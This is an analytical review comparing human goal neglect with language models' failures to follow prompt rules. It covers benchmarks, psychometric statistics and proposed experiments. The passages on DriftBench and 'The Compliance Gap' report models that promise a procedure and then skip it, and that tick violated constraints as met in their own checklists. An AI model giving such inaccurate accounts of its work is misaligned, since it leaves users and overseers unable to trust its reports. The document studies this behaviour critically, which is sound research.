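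Even the first part of that result is disputed. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them on verbal fluency. The fluency difference remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. The adjustment could not have removed it, because even a perfect correlation between the two tests would explain only 0.46 of the 1.30. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency cannot be reduced to fluid intelligence.

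The patients' deficit on the Stroop task remained after the same adjustment (p = .02). This result is more directly relevant to neglect because Kane and Engle treat some Stroop errors as lapses of goal maintenance, although this version of the task seems to have measured speed. Low fluid intelligence therefore probably explains some of frontal patients' errors, but not all of them. If it doesn't explain their neglect of rules, the correlation in healthy people is a poor guide to why patients fail.

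### A general factor in models

Researchers look for a general factor in models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five core benchmarks. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. In batteries of human tests, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent, and in Duncan and colleagues' six tests it accounted for 41 per cent.

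In larger samples of models, the general factor explains less of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. A 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 65.6 per cent, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some researchers prefer more than one factor, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) mentions an analysis with separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer's estimate on a set of four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, but the later group contained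 only four models.

One of Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks was IFBench, a test of following unusual formatting rules. Its loading (roughly its correlation with the general factor) was 0.86, which is high but only the sixth highest of the ten, just below a test of reasoning over long documents (0.88). The benchmarks' loadings are so close together that their order could easily change with another set of models. In Duncan and colleagues' battery, by contrast, the rule score had a loading of 0.71, second only to the Culture Fair itself (0.79). IFBench also barely tests instruction load, since benchmarks of this type mostly use prompts with one or two rules, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexIF*.

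The general factor in models may not correspond to fluid intelligence. Ilić and Gignac concluded that it reflects achievement, which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of grid puzzles that psychologists regard as one of the best measures of fluid intelligence. Scores on it were almost unrelated to the models' average on general benchmarks (r = 0.09). The models read images badly, which may fully explain this result, but researchers still can't assume that a test measures the same thing in models as in people.

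### Finishing the job without following the instructions

A capable agent can still fail to follow instructions when a job can be done in several ways and the user wants one in particular. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 500 published "skills", which are folders of instructions that tell an agent how to do a certain type of work. One skill, for example, tells the agent to use a new version of a command-line program instead of the old one. The researchers generated about 1,000 tasks from these skills and gave them to 19 combinations of model and agent software. A judge model gave each solution one score out of 100 for completing the task and another for following the skill's instructions.

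With the skill available, 17 of the 19 combinations scored between 84 and 98 for completion and between 57 and 88 for following instructions. The other two, which used Nvidia's Nemotron models, did badly on both. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same for completion, at 92.0 and 93.0, but scored 60.1 and 75.3 for following instructions.

Following instructions is related to ability, even though scores are bunched near the top of one scale and spread along the other. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published figures, is 0.92 across all 19 combinations and 0.91 without the Nemotron models. Some of this may come from having the same judge mark both aspects of the same solution. Completion scores from separate runs without the skill avoid that problem, and among the 17 combinations they still correlate at 0.79 with instruction-following scores from the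 runs with the skill.

The study shows a strong correlation with ability, with some exceptions such as Kimi, but it doesn't show that the failures were goal neglect. The researchers told each agent that the relevant skill was installed, but an agent that never opened the file, or skimmed it, would have scored badly without having the rule in its context. They also didn't vary the number of instructions while keeping the task the same. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's models took the top three places for following instructions, so the ranking could partly reflect bias towards them.

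Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated ability from its use more deliberately. In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, and the prompt explained that repeated measurements would help. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job. From this they simulated the tower it would build if it used that skill fully. If *T* is the average height of the towers, the score is:

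$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{T_{\text{actual}} - T_{\text{random}}}{T_{\text{full use}} - T_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The score is then 0.5.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task, and the length of the context did not explain the drop in performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on four tasks, so it looks like a fairly stable trait. But it was not strongly related to capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, yet did no better than the others when they also had to plan it.

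This seems to contradict the human pattern, in which more able people neglect less, but the comparison isn't fair. The score divides out the model's skill at each step, which removes some of its connection with ability, and Duncan and colleagues made no similar adjustment to their rule scores. The prompt also permitted repeated measurements without requiring them, so a model that took too few did not break a rule. The eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before acting because these kept inventing the environment's replies.

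### Why models make a poor sample

Krakauer lists several ways a set of models differs from a sample of people. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text. Each model is meant to improve on the last, so later models are better at everything. Companies also know which benchmarks matter and try to do well on them. On Krakauer's general factor, scaled from 0 to 100, OpenAI's models went from 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58 for GPT-4, 86 for GPT-4o and 100 for o1-preview. Almost any skill that improved over the same period would correlate with these scores.

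The correlation between resistance to neglect and general ability can easily be higher across models than across people. If each correlates at 0.8 with a model's release date, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same would happen if both correlated with the amount of computation used in training. A positive correlation across models is therefore about equally likely whether or not their failures share a cause with human neglect.

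Developers can also train models to follow instructions without making them better at much else. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 expert-written examples with a median of 19 requirements each. After this training, the model met 73.4 per cent of the requirements in new prompts of the same kind. A model about sixty times its size, without this training, met 73.9 per cent. If a company gives its newest and largest models the most training of this sort, instruction-following will correlate with general ability across its models, but the correlation will be caused by how the company distributed the training.

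The number of models causes another problem. To find a 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent cases, one converts it to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and converts the two ends back:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

In Duncan and colleagues' sample of 88 people, the correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.70. The same correlation across 20 independent models would have an interval of 0.17 to 0.81.

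But models from the same family are not independent. For *n* models in families of *m*, a rough estimate of the effective sample size is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between relatives on each of the two measures. If twenty models came from five families of four, and relatives correlated at 0.79 on both measures, the twenty would provide about as much information as 7 independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.57 would then run from −0.32 to 0.93, which covers everything from a modest negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one.

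### A stricter test

Duncan and colleagues' comparison with other memory tests suggests a better approach. If a goal-maintenance limit is part of general ability in models, the harm done by extra rules should track the general factor more closely than other, simpler skills do. For the support chatbot, an experimenter could measure three things in each model:

- How often it follows the ban on numbered lists when that is the only rule (*S*).
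- How often it follows the same ban when the prompt also contains many inactive rules (*L*).
- How often it can find and quote a given rule in that longer prompt (*R*).

Resistance to load is then the change in log odds between the first two:

$$K = \ln\frac{L}{1-L} - \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$$

A model that goes from 98 per cent compliance to 90 has a *K* of −1.69, and one that goes from 98 to 95 has a *K* of −0.95. With *G* as the model's score on a general factor that leaves out instruction-following benchmarks, the prediction is:

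$$r(K,G) > r(S,G) \quad\text{and}\quad r(K,G) > r(R,G)$$

Both inequalities should also hold within families, after the experimenter subtracts each family's average from its members' scores. This removes the effect of data and methods that a whole family shares. It doesn't remove the effect of size, so the comparison with *S* and *R* is still necessary.

If every model can quote the rule every time, *R* can't correlate with anything and *K* will have the stronger correlation by default, so the retrieval question has to be hard enough that scores vary. *K* is a difference between two noisy scores, which makes it noisier than either, so its correlation could look weaker than it is, as spatial span's did. Running many more prompts would largely fix that.

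More prompts won't make up for a shortage of models. If 20 independent models produced exactly the correlations that Duncan and colleagues found for the rule score and operation span (0.57 and 0.35), the difference between the two correlations would not be close to significant (p ≈ .19, one-tailed). It would take about 60 independent models to reach the usual threshold.

The closest existing evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested 14 models on conversations containing one, two or three formatting rules. With one rule, the Claude and open-weight models passed between 16 and 41 per cent of tasks. With three, each model's pass rate fell to about a third of its one-rule rate, however high that had been. Only two Gemini models did better, falling to about half. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are mostly no more robust as rules accumulate, contrary to what we would expect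 if neglect tracked general ability.

However, the share of tasks that a model still passes isn't the same as *K*. Under independent errors, a model that starts at 41 per cent with one rule would keep about a sixth of that rate with three, and one that starts at 16 per cent would keep only about a fortieth. Both kept a third, so the three-rule tasks must have been unusually easy, likely in part because the researchers discarded any task that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts, which would remove the hardest combinations. They also found that, within the Qwen3.5 family, letting a model reason before answering raised its overall pass rate by 12 to 15 points, while going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised it by about 7. A within-family comparison therefore has to keep reasoning on or off throughout.

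The larger problem is that accuracy on each rule hardly changed as rules were added, staying between 33 and 40 per cent. The studies that found a clear fall in per-rule accuracy used longer lists, often of ten rules or more. Three rules may be too few to produce the kind of neglect that might correlate with general ability.

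## Can the neglected rule still be stated?

Healthy people can usually state a rule they have neglected, but in experiments with several rules they had forgotten or garbled the neglected one in roughly a third to a half of cases. Language models restate broken rules almost perfectly, but the rule is still in the prompt when they answer, so they may only be copying it.

### How often people remember the rule

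After each of two tasks, Duncan and colleagues asked the 88 participants how they would respond to each kind of display. Participants answered correctly for 65 per cent of the rules they had neglected. Each participant had ten rules and neglected 28 per cent of them on average, so there were about 160 cases in which someone could still state the rule they had neglected and about 86 in which they could not.

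Bhandari and Duncan took every sub-task in which a person got half or fewer of the critical or regular trials right, and checked whether following the rules as that person described them would have produced the same errors. In the first experiment, forgetting the rules explained 9 of 30 failures on critical trials and 8 of 19 on regular ones. In the second, it explained 23 of 48 and 13 of 28. Across both experiments, it explained 42 per cent of the failures.

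These figures could be wrong in either direction. The recall test came at the end, and someone who had followed the wrong rule for 160 trials may have come to remember it as the right one. In that case, the neglect would have caused the forgetting rather than resulted from it. But the questions also made recall easier. People were asked what to do when they saw a dot below the lower-case letter, which reminded them to look for a dot, and nothing on the screen did that during the task. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that a final recall test may provide better cues than the task does, because it is more like the setting in which people learned the rules.

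Recall was better in the letter-monitoring task, where all 90 healthy adults could state the rule. But that task has one main rule to remember, and people may have been able to read the answer off the slips of paper on the table.

### The frontal lobe paradox

All of these participants were healthy. For frontal patients, the claim that recall is spared depends mostly on clinical descriptions. Clinicians call the broader pattern the "frontal lobe paradox", in which a patient can describe a sensible course of action and do well in interviews and tests, but can't manage everyday life. The best-known example is EVR, an accountant who lost parts of both frontal lobes to surgery. EVR still had an IQ over 130 and did well on tests of executive function, but could no longer do the job, and even simple tasks took hours.

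The literature on the paradox is thin. In the summer of 2021, a search of five databases and search engines produced 20,537 results, of which only 28 were relevant. Those 28 included news articles and a briefing for members of the British parliament. Only seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position papers, which mostly relied on a handful of cases from 1936 to 1986 and often cited each other.

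This undermines the idea that the paradox is well documented, and it means no one knows how common the paradox is among frontal patients. It doesn't show that the old cases were wrong. It has little bearing on Duncan's experiments, since "goal neglect" was not among the search terms and the evidence from healthy people doesn't depend on case studies. One person did most of the screening, so the search may have missed some work.

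The paradox also differs somewhat from goal neglect. EVR had difficulties with ordinary life, where people aren't given a list of rules. A patient could have the same difficulties and still follow every instruction in a laboratory task. Luria's office worker is a much closer match, but she was one patient, with damage well beyond the frontal lobes. The evidence doesn't include a count of how many neglected rules a group of frontal patients can still state, which is needed for comparison with the 65 per cent in healthy adults.

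### Restating a brief while departing from it

Many counts exist for language models. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) used a test called DriftBench to measure whether models keep to a research brief while they revise a proposal. DriftBench has 38 briefs from 24 fields, each with an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief asks for a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles outbreaks in American counties, and one of its constraints is to exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

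Seven models worked on every brief in four conditions, normally twice in each, which gave 2,116 usable runs:

- In the single-reply condition, the model wrote one proposal.
- In the neutral condition, it wrote a first proposal, the user said "Continue" four times, and it then wrote a final version.
- In the pressure condition, the four middle messages asked it to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design, add a component and tighten the causal argument.
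- In the checkpointed condition, it received the same requests, with a prompt to go back over the brief after the second and fourth replies.

After each of the first five replies in the longer conversations, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves exactly. The answer never went back into the original conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder. Average accuracy on the last of these recall probes was 97.3 per cent. The shortfall was mostly due to an output limit that cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. With a higher limit, that model scored 100 per cent.

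A judge model then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 for keeping to the constraints. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated at least 80 per cent of the brief correctly but its proposal scored below 4. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave very different rates:

| Model | Pressure, Opus judging (%) | Pressure, GPT-5.4 judging (%) | With checkpoints (%) |
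|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4 | 96.1 | 92.1 |

GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet's checkpointed runs, and Opus judged those of every other model. Sonnet's 86.8 per cent is therefore comparable with its 98.7 per cent, not with its 75.0 per cent.

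The judges disagree so much because most proposals scored either 3 or 4, and the cut-off for a violation falls between those scores. A score of 3 means that the proposal violated nothing but stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously. When Opus judged, 91 per cent of the proposals counted as violations had scored 3. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on average, which put many of them below the cut-off. This gap was about the same in the single-reply and pressure conditions, so both judges' scores show that models do worse under pressure, but they give different failure rates.

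Much of the failure also happens without pressure. On the main set of scores, proposals fell below 4 in 33 per cent of single-reply runs, 31 per cent of neutral runs and 53 per cent of pressure runs. Flash-Lite scored below 4 on 42 per cent of its first proposals, before the user had asked for any changes. The share rose to 79 per cent at the first request for more novelty and then changed little.

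### What human raters found

Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated 110 of the proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Each proposal received three ratings, and Kruthof used the median for each constraint. Among the 109 runs in the final sample, the raters found an outright violation in 2 of 26 single-reply proposals (8 per cent) and 15 of 41 pressure proposals (37 per cent).

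The human ratings are the best evidence that models break constraints they can restate. On 486 constraints that both people and a judge model checked individually, people marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. But the raters varied a lot. One found 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, while another found 86 in a different set. Unlike the raters, the judge saw the checklist in which each model marked the constraints as met, which may have made the judge less likely to mark violations. The 37 per cent figure is rough but probably more meaningful than any rate in the table, because it leaves out constraints that a model only stretched.

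### Forgetting, conflict and the number of constraints

If models were losing track of the brief, making them go back over it should have helped. It helped Qwen, whose rate fell by 19 points, and Sonnet, whose rate fell by 12. Sonnet's true improvement may be larger, because an output limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete ones, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20. Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro barely changed. The human raters found violations in 10 of 28 proposals written with checkpoints, about the same share as without them.

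Runs with more constraints weren't detectably more likely to fail. Each extra constraint multiplied the odds of a knows-but-violates run by an estimated 1.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.65. This is weak evidence about instruction load, because the number of constraints ranged only from five to eight and varied only between briefs. A fair test would add constraints to the same brief, as Harada and colleagues did with their writing tasks.

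These failures may also not be neglect. Kruthof leaves open whether the models were favouring the latest message, but argues that this can't be the full explanation because they behaved so differently under identical prompts. That isn't a strong argument, since models may differ in how readily they give way to a user. A better argument is that the system prompt told every model to refuse any change that would break a constraint, so the constraints explicitly took priority.

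The requests may also have made the constraints harder to satisfy. A proposal with more components is harder to keep within a fixed budget, however well the model tracks the budget. In the pressure runs, judges marked 26 per cent of checks on resource limits as stretched or violated, compared with 4 per cent of checks on prohibitions. But the briefs contained only seven resource limits in total, and Kruthof found no reliable evidence that pressure affected some types of constraint more than others.

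One failure in the measles study is hard to blame on pressure or difficulty. In its first proposal, Flash-Lite excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000, and it repeated this mistake in every later checklist. Using the correct cutoff would have been no harder. When asked for the constraints, it gave 1,000 after the second and fourth replies and the correct 10,000 after the fifth, so it did not consistently state the rule it was breaking. By then its context held both the brief and its own mistake, and it may have copied sometimes from one and sometimes from the other.

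### Copying is not remembering

Kruthof says the probe does not test memory, because the whole conversation, including the brief, is in the model's context. The question also specifies what information to retrieve, so the right passage is easy to find. The model can reproduce the constraints word for word without working out what any of them requires. It could repeat "no counties with fewer than 10,000 flurbs" just as accurately, even though "flurbs" is a made-up word.

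When a person repeats a spoken rule from memory, the experimenter learns that the person hasn't forgotten it. If Luria's patient had instead read the instruction aloud from a card, she would have shown only that she could read. A model can likewise copy a rule from its prompt. The experimenter can confirm that the rule is still available by checking the prompt, so even a perfect recitation adds very little.

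Giving people a printed list of the rules would make the comparison fairer than taking the brief away from the models before asking, because a model that breaks a rule it no longer has isn't neglecting it. Bhandari and Duncan's tasks are slow enough for people to consult the list as they work. If they still broke many of the rules, their failures would look more like the models'. If they hardly broke any, human neglect would seem to depend on working from memory, which the models don't have to do.

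In the recall test, people and models are asked directly for the rule, whereas during the task they have to apply it without being asked for it. This may be why both can pass the recall test and fail the task. But this similarity is too general to be evidence of a shared mechanism, since a search engine also finds a document more easily when the query names it.

### Promising to follow a rule

Some reports of models "knowing" a rule are based on the models' promises to follow it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied instructions about how to do a job, such as opening 50 files one at a time instead of processing them all with a single command. Shin compared what six models said they would do with the log of what they did. In the plainest version of the task, no model opened the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions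 but bypassed it each time.

The zero is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because Shin describes the plainest version as "check these files", and those words alone don't rule out a single command. When the prompt told six models, all now old, not to read the files as a batch, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93 per cent of the time and Mistral Small 90 per cent. Llama 3.3 complied only 10 per cent of the time and GPT-4o never did, so some models did break a clear rule.

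Compliance also depended heavily on the type of job. The models almost always recorded a reason for each decision when told to (97 per cent of sessions), but rarely hid personal details before analysing a document (4 per cent). Shin attributes this to training that rewards what a model writes rather than how it does the work. A model that skips the files can earn the same reward as one that reads them all, provided it writes the same report. Shin offers a proof that the gap between promise and action is inevitable, but the argument shows only that such training gives a model no reason to keep its promise, not that the model will break it.

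A promise to follow a rule is weaker evidence than a restatement of it. "Yes, I will read each file individually" repeats most of the user's request, and people tend to rate such replies highly whether or not the model then follows the rule. The promise also comes before the work, so it can't show whether the rule was still available when the model failed. The human counterpart is the patient who said "I will raise my fist" while raising a finger, although she spoke during the action rather than before it.

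Nine people who read only the models' written output could not tell which promises the models had kept. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. This is a particular problem for instructions about method, which have to be checked against a log, while a numbered list or a wrong population limit is visible in the reply itself.

### Noticing that one has broken a rule

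A person or model can notice a failure only by comparing the rule with what they did. People vary a great deal in how well they do this, from Carroll and Bright's participants, who exclaimed at their own mistakes, to Luria's office worker, who claimed to have tapped when she hadn't.

Models can look a lot like the office worker. Kruthof's prompts asked for a checklist of constraints at the end of each proposal. In the pressure and checkpointed runs of the five commercial models, a judge found 282 cases in which a proposal stretched or violated a constraint. In 229 of these, the model's own checklist included the constraint. The models marked it as met in 223 cases, gave no verdict in 6 and never marked it as broken.

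The models also flagged none of the 4,052 checklist constraints that the judge considered satisfied, so they may have been filling in a form in the usual way rather than checking anything. Some of their ticks may also have been right, since most of the 282 cases were only stretches. Another model reviewed 50 of them and agreed that the proposal departed from the constraint in 6, disagreed in 19 and couldn't tell in 25. The judge found a clear violation in only 14 of the 282 cases. Seven of those 14 constraints appeared in a checklist, and the models flagged none of them.

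To find out whether a model can notice its failures, one has to count correct alarms and false ones. Let *H* be the share of broken rules that it flags and *F* the share of obeyed rules that it wrongly flags. Its ability to tell them apart is then:

$$A = H - F$$

A model that flags 60 per cent of the rules it broke and 10 per cent of those it obeyed has an *A* of 0.5. A model that flags every rule, or none, has an *A* of 0. In Kruthof's checklists, *H* and *F* were both 0. The same measure would work for people if the experimenter asked them after each block which rules they had followed.

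### A fairer test

Suppose the support chatbot has just broken its rule that answers about routers must not contain numbered lists. An experimenter could make three copies of the conversation and ask a different question in each:

1. Which of these four sentences means the same as your rule about router answers? The wrong ones might ban bullet points as well, or apply to billing questions too. None of the four should reuse the rule's wording, so that copying doesn't help.
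2. Which of these three draft replies would break your rules? One answers a new router question in numbered steps, one answers it in a paragraph, and one answers a billing question in numbered steps. Only the first breaks the rule.
3. Does the reply you have just written break any of your rules? The question shouldn't mention lists, and the experimenter should ask it equally often after replies that obeyed the rule.

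If the chatbot fails the first or second question, it may not have understood the rule, in which case its failure to follow the rule is not goal neglect. Passing both is much better evidence of neglect than reciting the rule. The third question tests whether the chatbot notices the problem, which it could fail to do even if it understood the rule.

In the measles study, the second question might have been whether a county with 5,000 residents could be included. If a model recited the limit of 10,000 and then said yes, its recitation would have been weak evidence that it understood the rule. The human experiments were closer to this kind of test, since Duncan and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a given display instead of asking them to recite the instructions.

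People can't be copied, and asking them about a rule halfway through a task would remind them of it. Researchers could instead stop some randomly chosen participants early in the task, ask them the questions and end their session there. That would also show whether the people who misstate a rule at the end could state it correctly at the start.

The results need a comparison with rules that were obeyed. For each question, the experimenter would calculate:

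$$\Delta = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{obeyed}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{broken})$$

Duncan and colleagues' 65 per cent is hard to interpret because they didn't report how often people could state the rules they had followed. If that figure was 95 per cent, *Δ* would be 30 points, and forgetting would accompany much of the neglect. If it was 70 per cent, whether people remembered a rule would have had little to do with whether they followed it. The comparison should be between people who followed and people who neglected the same rule, since some rules are harder both to remember and to follow. In Duncan and colleagues' experiment, neglect ranged from 19 to 42 per cent depending on the rule.

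For DriftBench, *Δ* almost has to be zero, because the models restated nearly every rule whether or not they followed it. With so few recall failures, the test can't show that recall and compliance are unrelated. The new questions would have to be hard enough that models get some wrong.

### Obeying a rule that one cannot state

Even a fair test might show only that stating a rule is easier than following it. A weak trace of the rule could be enough to answer a direct question but not to control behaviour. If explicit memory and the task model are separate, as Duncan's theory holds, people should also sometimes follow rules they can't state.

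Neuropsychologists call a pair of opposite patterns like this a double dissociation, and treat it as better evidence for separate processes than either pattern alone. People with severe amnesia are an obvious group to test. They would need to learn a rule, practise it and then keep following it after they could no longer describe it. A fairly short practice might be enough, because behaviour settled quickly in Bhandari and Duncan's tasks.

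The closest finding in models concerns safety policies shaped by training, not instructions given in a prompt. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, found that o4-mini kept to its own stated policies more consistently than three other models, but that it gave no clear policy for 29 per cent of the categories of harm. This is therefore not a case of a model following an instruction it can't state.

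When the instructions are in the prompt, the reverse pattern, in which the chatbot obeys a rule it can't identify, will be hard to find if the question points directly to the rule. The experimenter could bury the ban on numbered lists among hundreds of other rules and ask which one, if any, affected the layout of the last reply. Sometimes the chatbot would obey the ban and name the wrong rule or none at all. That would be weak evidence by itself, since the chatbot may have written a paragraph only because it suited the question. The experimenter would need to ask the same router questions without the ban in the prompt, and show that the ban reduced numbered lists even in conversations where the chatbot couldn't identify it.

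## Do the same interventions change neglect in both?

Reminders reduce neglect in both people and language models. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a reminder helps almost anyone who has missed something. Paracetamol relieves headaches from both flu and hangovers, though their causes differ. An intervention is more informative when one explanation predicts that it will work and a rival explanation predicts that it won't.

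### Prompts and corrections

Duncan and Baddeley tried to correct neglect in the letter-monitoring task as well as measure it. All 90 adults had to state the rule after the first block. During the second block, the experimenters also asked half of them after every trial which sign had appeared, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the 15 people who had ignored the sign throughout the first block then began to use it.

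Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement after the prompts. Of the 16 people who failed the first two sets of trials, only one passed the third, but six of the remaining 15 passed the first set after the prompts. The questions after each trial worked best, but some people recovered after just stating the rule. Asking people to state the rule therefore acts as a mild treatment as well as testing their recall.

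With two later groups, the experimenters also pointed out each mistake. The figures for those groups come from the published pass rates.

| Group | Passed no set in the first block | Recovered after prompts | Recovered after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 adults | 15 | 7 | Not tested |
| 41 adults aged 60 to 70 | 17 | 6 | The other 11 |
| 38 adults who also responded to dots | 8 | Not tested separately | 8 |

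Prompts helped 13 of 32 people, and corrections helped the other 19. But a correction repeats the rule, points out that it was broken and gives people a reason to try harder, so it should work whether the cause was a crowded task model, poor monitoring or lack of effort.

Corrections may be more useful for comparing healthy people with frontal patients. Duncan and Baddeley mention a patient who received scissors and string with an instruction not to cut yet. The patient began cutting at once and, when someone pointed this out, kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." Luria's office worker also failed to tap after the researchers went over the instruction again. If many frontal patients resist corrections that work for healthy adults, their neglect is probably not just a more severe form of the healthy kind. But two memorable cases can't establish that, and Duncan and Baddeley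 didn't report the results of the various prompts they tried on their seven patients.

### Alerts that carry no information

A beep contains no instructions, so it should help people who still have a goal stored but aren't acting on it, but not people who have forgotten the goal.

In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), Tom Manly and colleagues gave ten people with brain injuries 15 minutes to do some of each of five jobs that would together take more than an hour. Many stayed too long on one job. When tones interrupted them as a cue to think about their overall goal, they did significantly better, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from healthy people of similar age and IQ. With only ten patients, though, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

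Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, moved the test into everyday life. Twenty people with brain injuries had to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. They first learned to treat the word "STOP!" as a cue to pause and review their goals. On five randomly chosen days they received eight texts containing only that word, and they did much better on those days. No text came within an hour of a call, which was too far away to work as an alarm, so the texts probably prompted people to renew their intention to call.

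A larger trial by Gracey, Fish and colleagues, *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring*, found a smaller benefit. It randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to one of two three-week programmes. The first group had two training sessions on managing goals, followed by eight "STOP" texts each working day. The control group received information about brain injury, played Tetris and got eight texts asking them to ignore the messages. The control group then switched to the goal programme, while the first group stopped receiving texts.

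The 59 people who finished achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions during the goal programme than outside it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). On a phone-call task, which the researchers scored from answerphone records, the gain was 7 points (2 to 11.8). However, when they compared everyone as originally assigned at the end of the first three weeks, the difference was only 1 point (−9 to 11). That comparison best preserves the randomisation but had little chance of detecting a small effect, so the benefit is plausible but far from certain.

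The goal programme combined training with texts, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. Fish and colleagues isolated the effect of the texts by giving everyone the training and varying only the texts from day to day. Gracey and colleagues also detected a benefit only while the texts were arriving, and scores on executive tests did not improve. This suggests that the alerts compensated for the problem but did not cure it.

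These results are the best human evidence that goals can be stored but inactive. They fit the monitoring explanation especially well, because making a phone call at three o'clock is a delayed intention and does not involve many similar rules. They are less relevant to the letter-monitoring task. The patients had various brain injuries, mostly from trauma or stroke in the larger trial, and the researchers did not select them for frontal damage. The alerts also had some content, because training had taught people what to do when one arrived.

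### Training people to manage their goals

Goal management training is a longer treatment that teaches people to pause, recall their goal, divide it into steps and check their progress. Stamenova and Levine (2019), in *Effectiveness of Goal Management Training® in Improving Executive Functions*, pooled 21 studies available by February 2017. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means people improved by half the typical spread of scores.

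The training's average effect was smallest for executive functioning (0.23), followed by long-term memory (0.27), mental health (0.31), practical everyday activities (0.39) and working memory (0.44). These gains are useful but spread widely, and greater confidence or regular contact with a therapist could account for some of them. The training also depends partly on the ability it is meant to improve, since someone who neglects instructions may neglect the instruction to stop and check.

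Extra training on long lists of requirements also makes models better at following instructions. This result is no more informative than the one in people, because practice improves performance at most things.

### Moving the rules closer to the reply

One of the clearest results on restating rules to models comes from *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. Between questions, the user added up to six formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, and each rule stayed in force until the end. Average per-rule accuracy fell from 81 per cent at the first turn to 64 per cent at the twentieth.

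The researchers then repeated all the rules at the end of the input, which raised accuracy over the whole set by an average of 22.3 points. Accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent for Gemini, 65 to 86 for GPT-4o and 77 to 97 for Sonnet. The repetition removed only about half of Gemini's failures, compared with nearly nine-tenths of Sonnet's, so Gemini evidently had some other difficulty with the rules.

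Epstein and colleagues conclude that the main problem was finding the rules in a long conversation. They may be right, but repeating the rules changed several things at once. It put the rules next to the reply, gathered them into one list, stated each one twice and placed them after any mistakes the model had already made. Mittal's more recent prompts also changed more than one thing, by making a rule more prominent and ending with a reminder.

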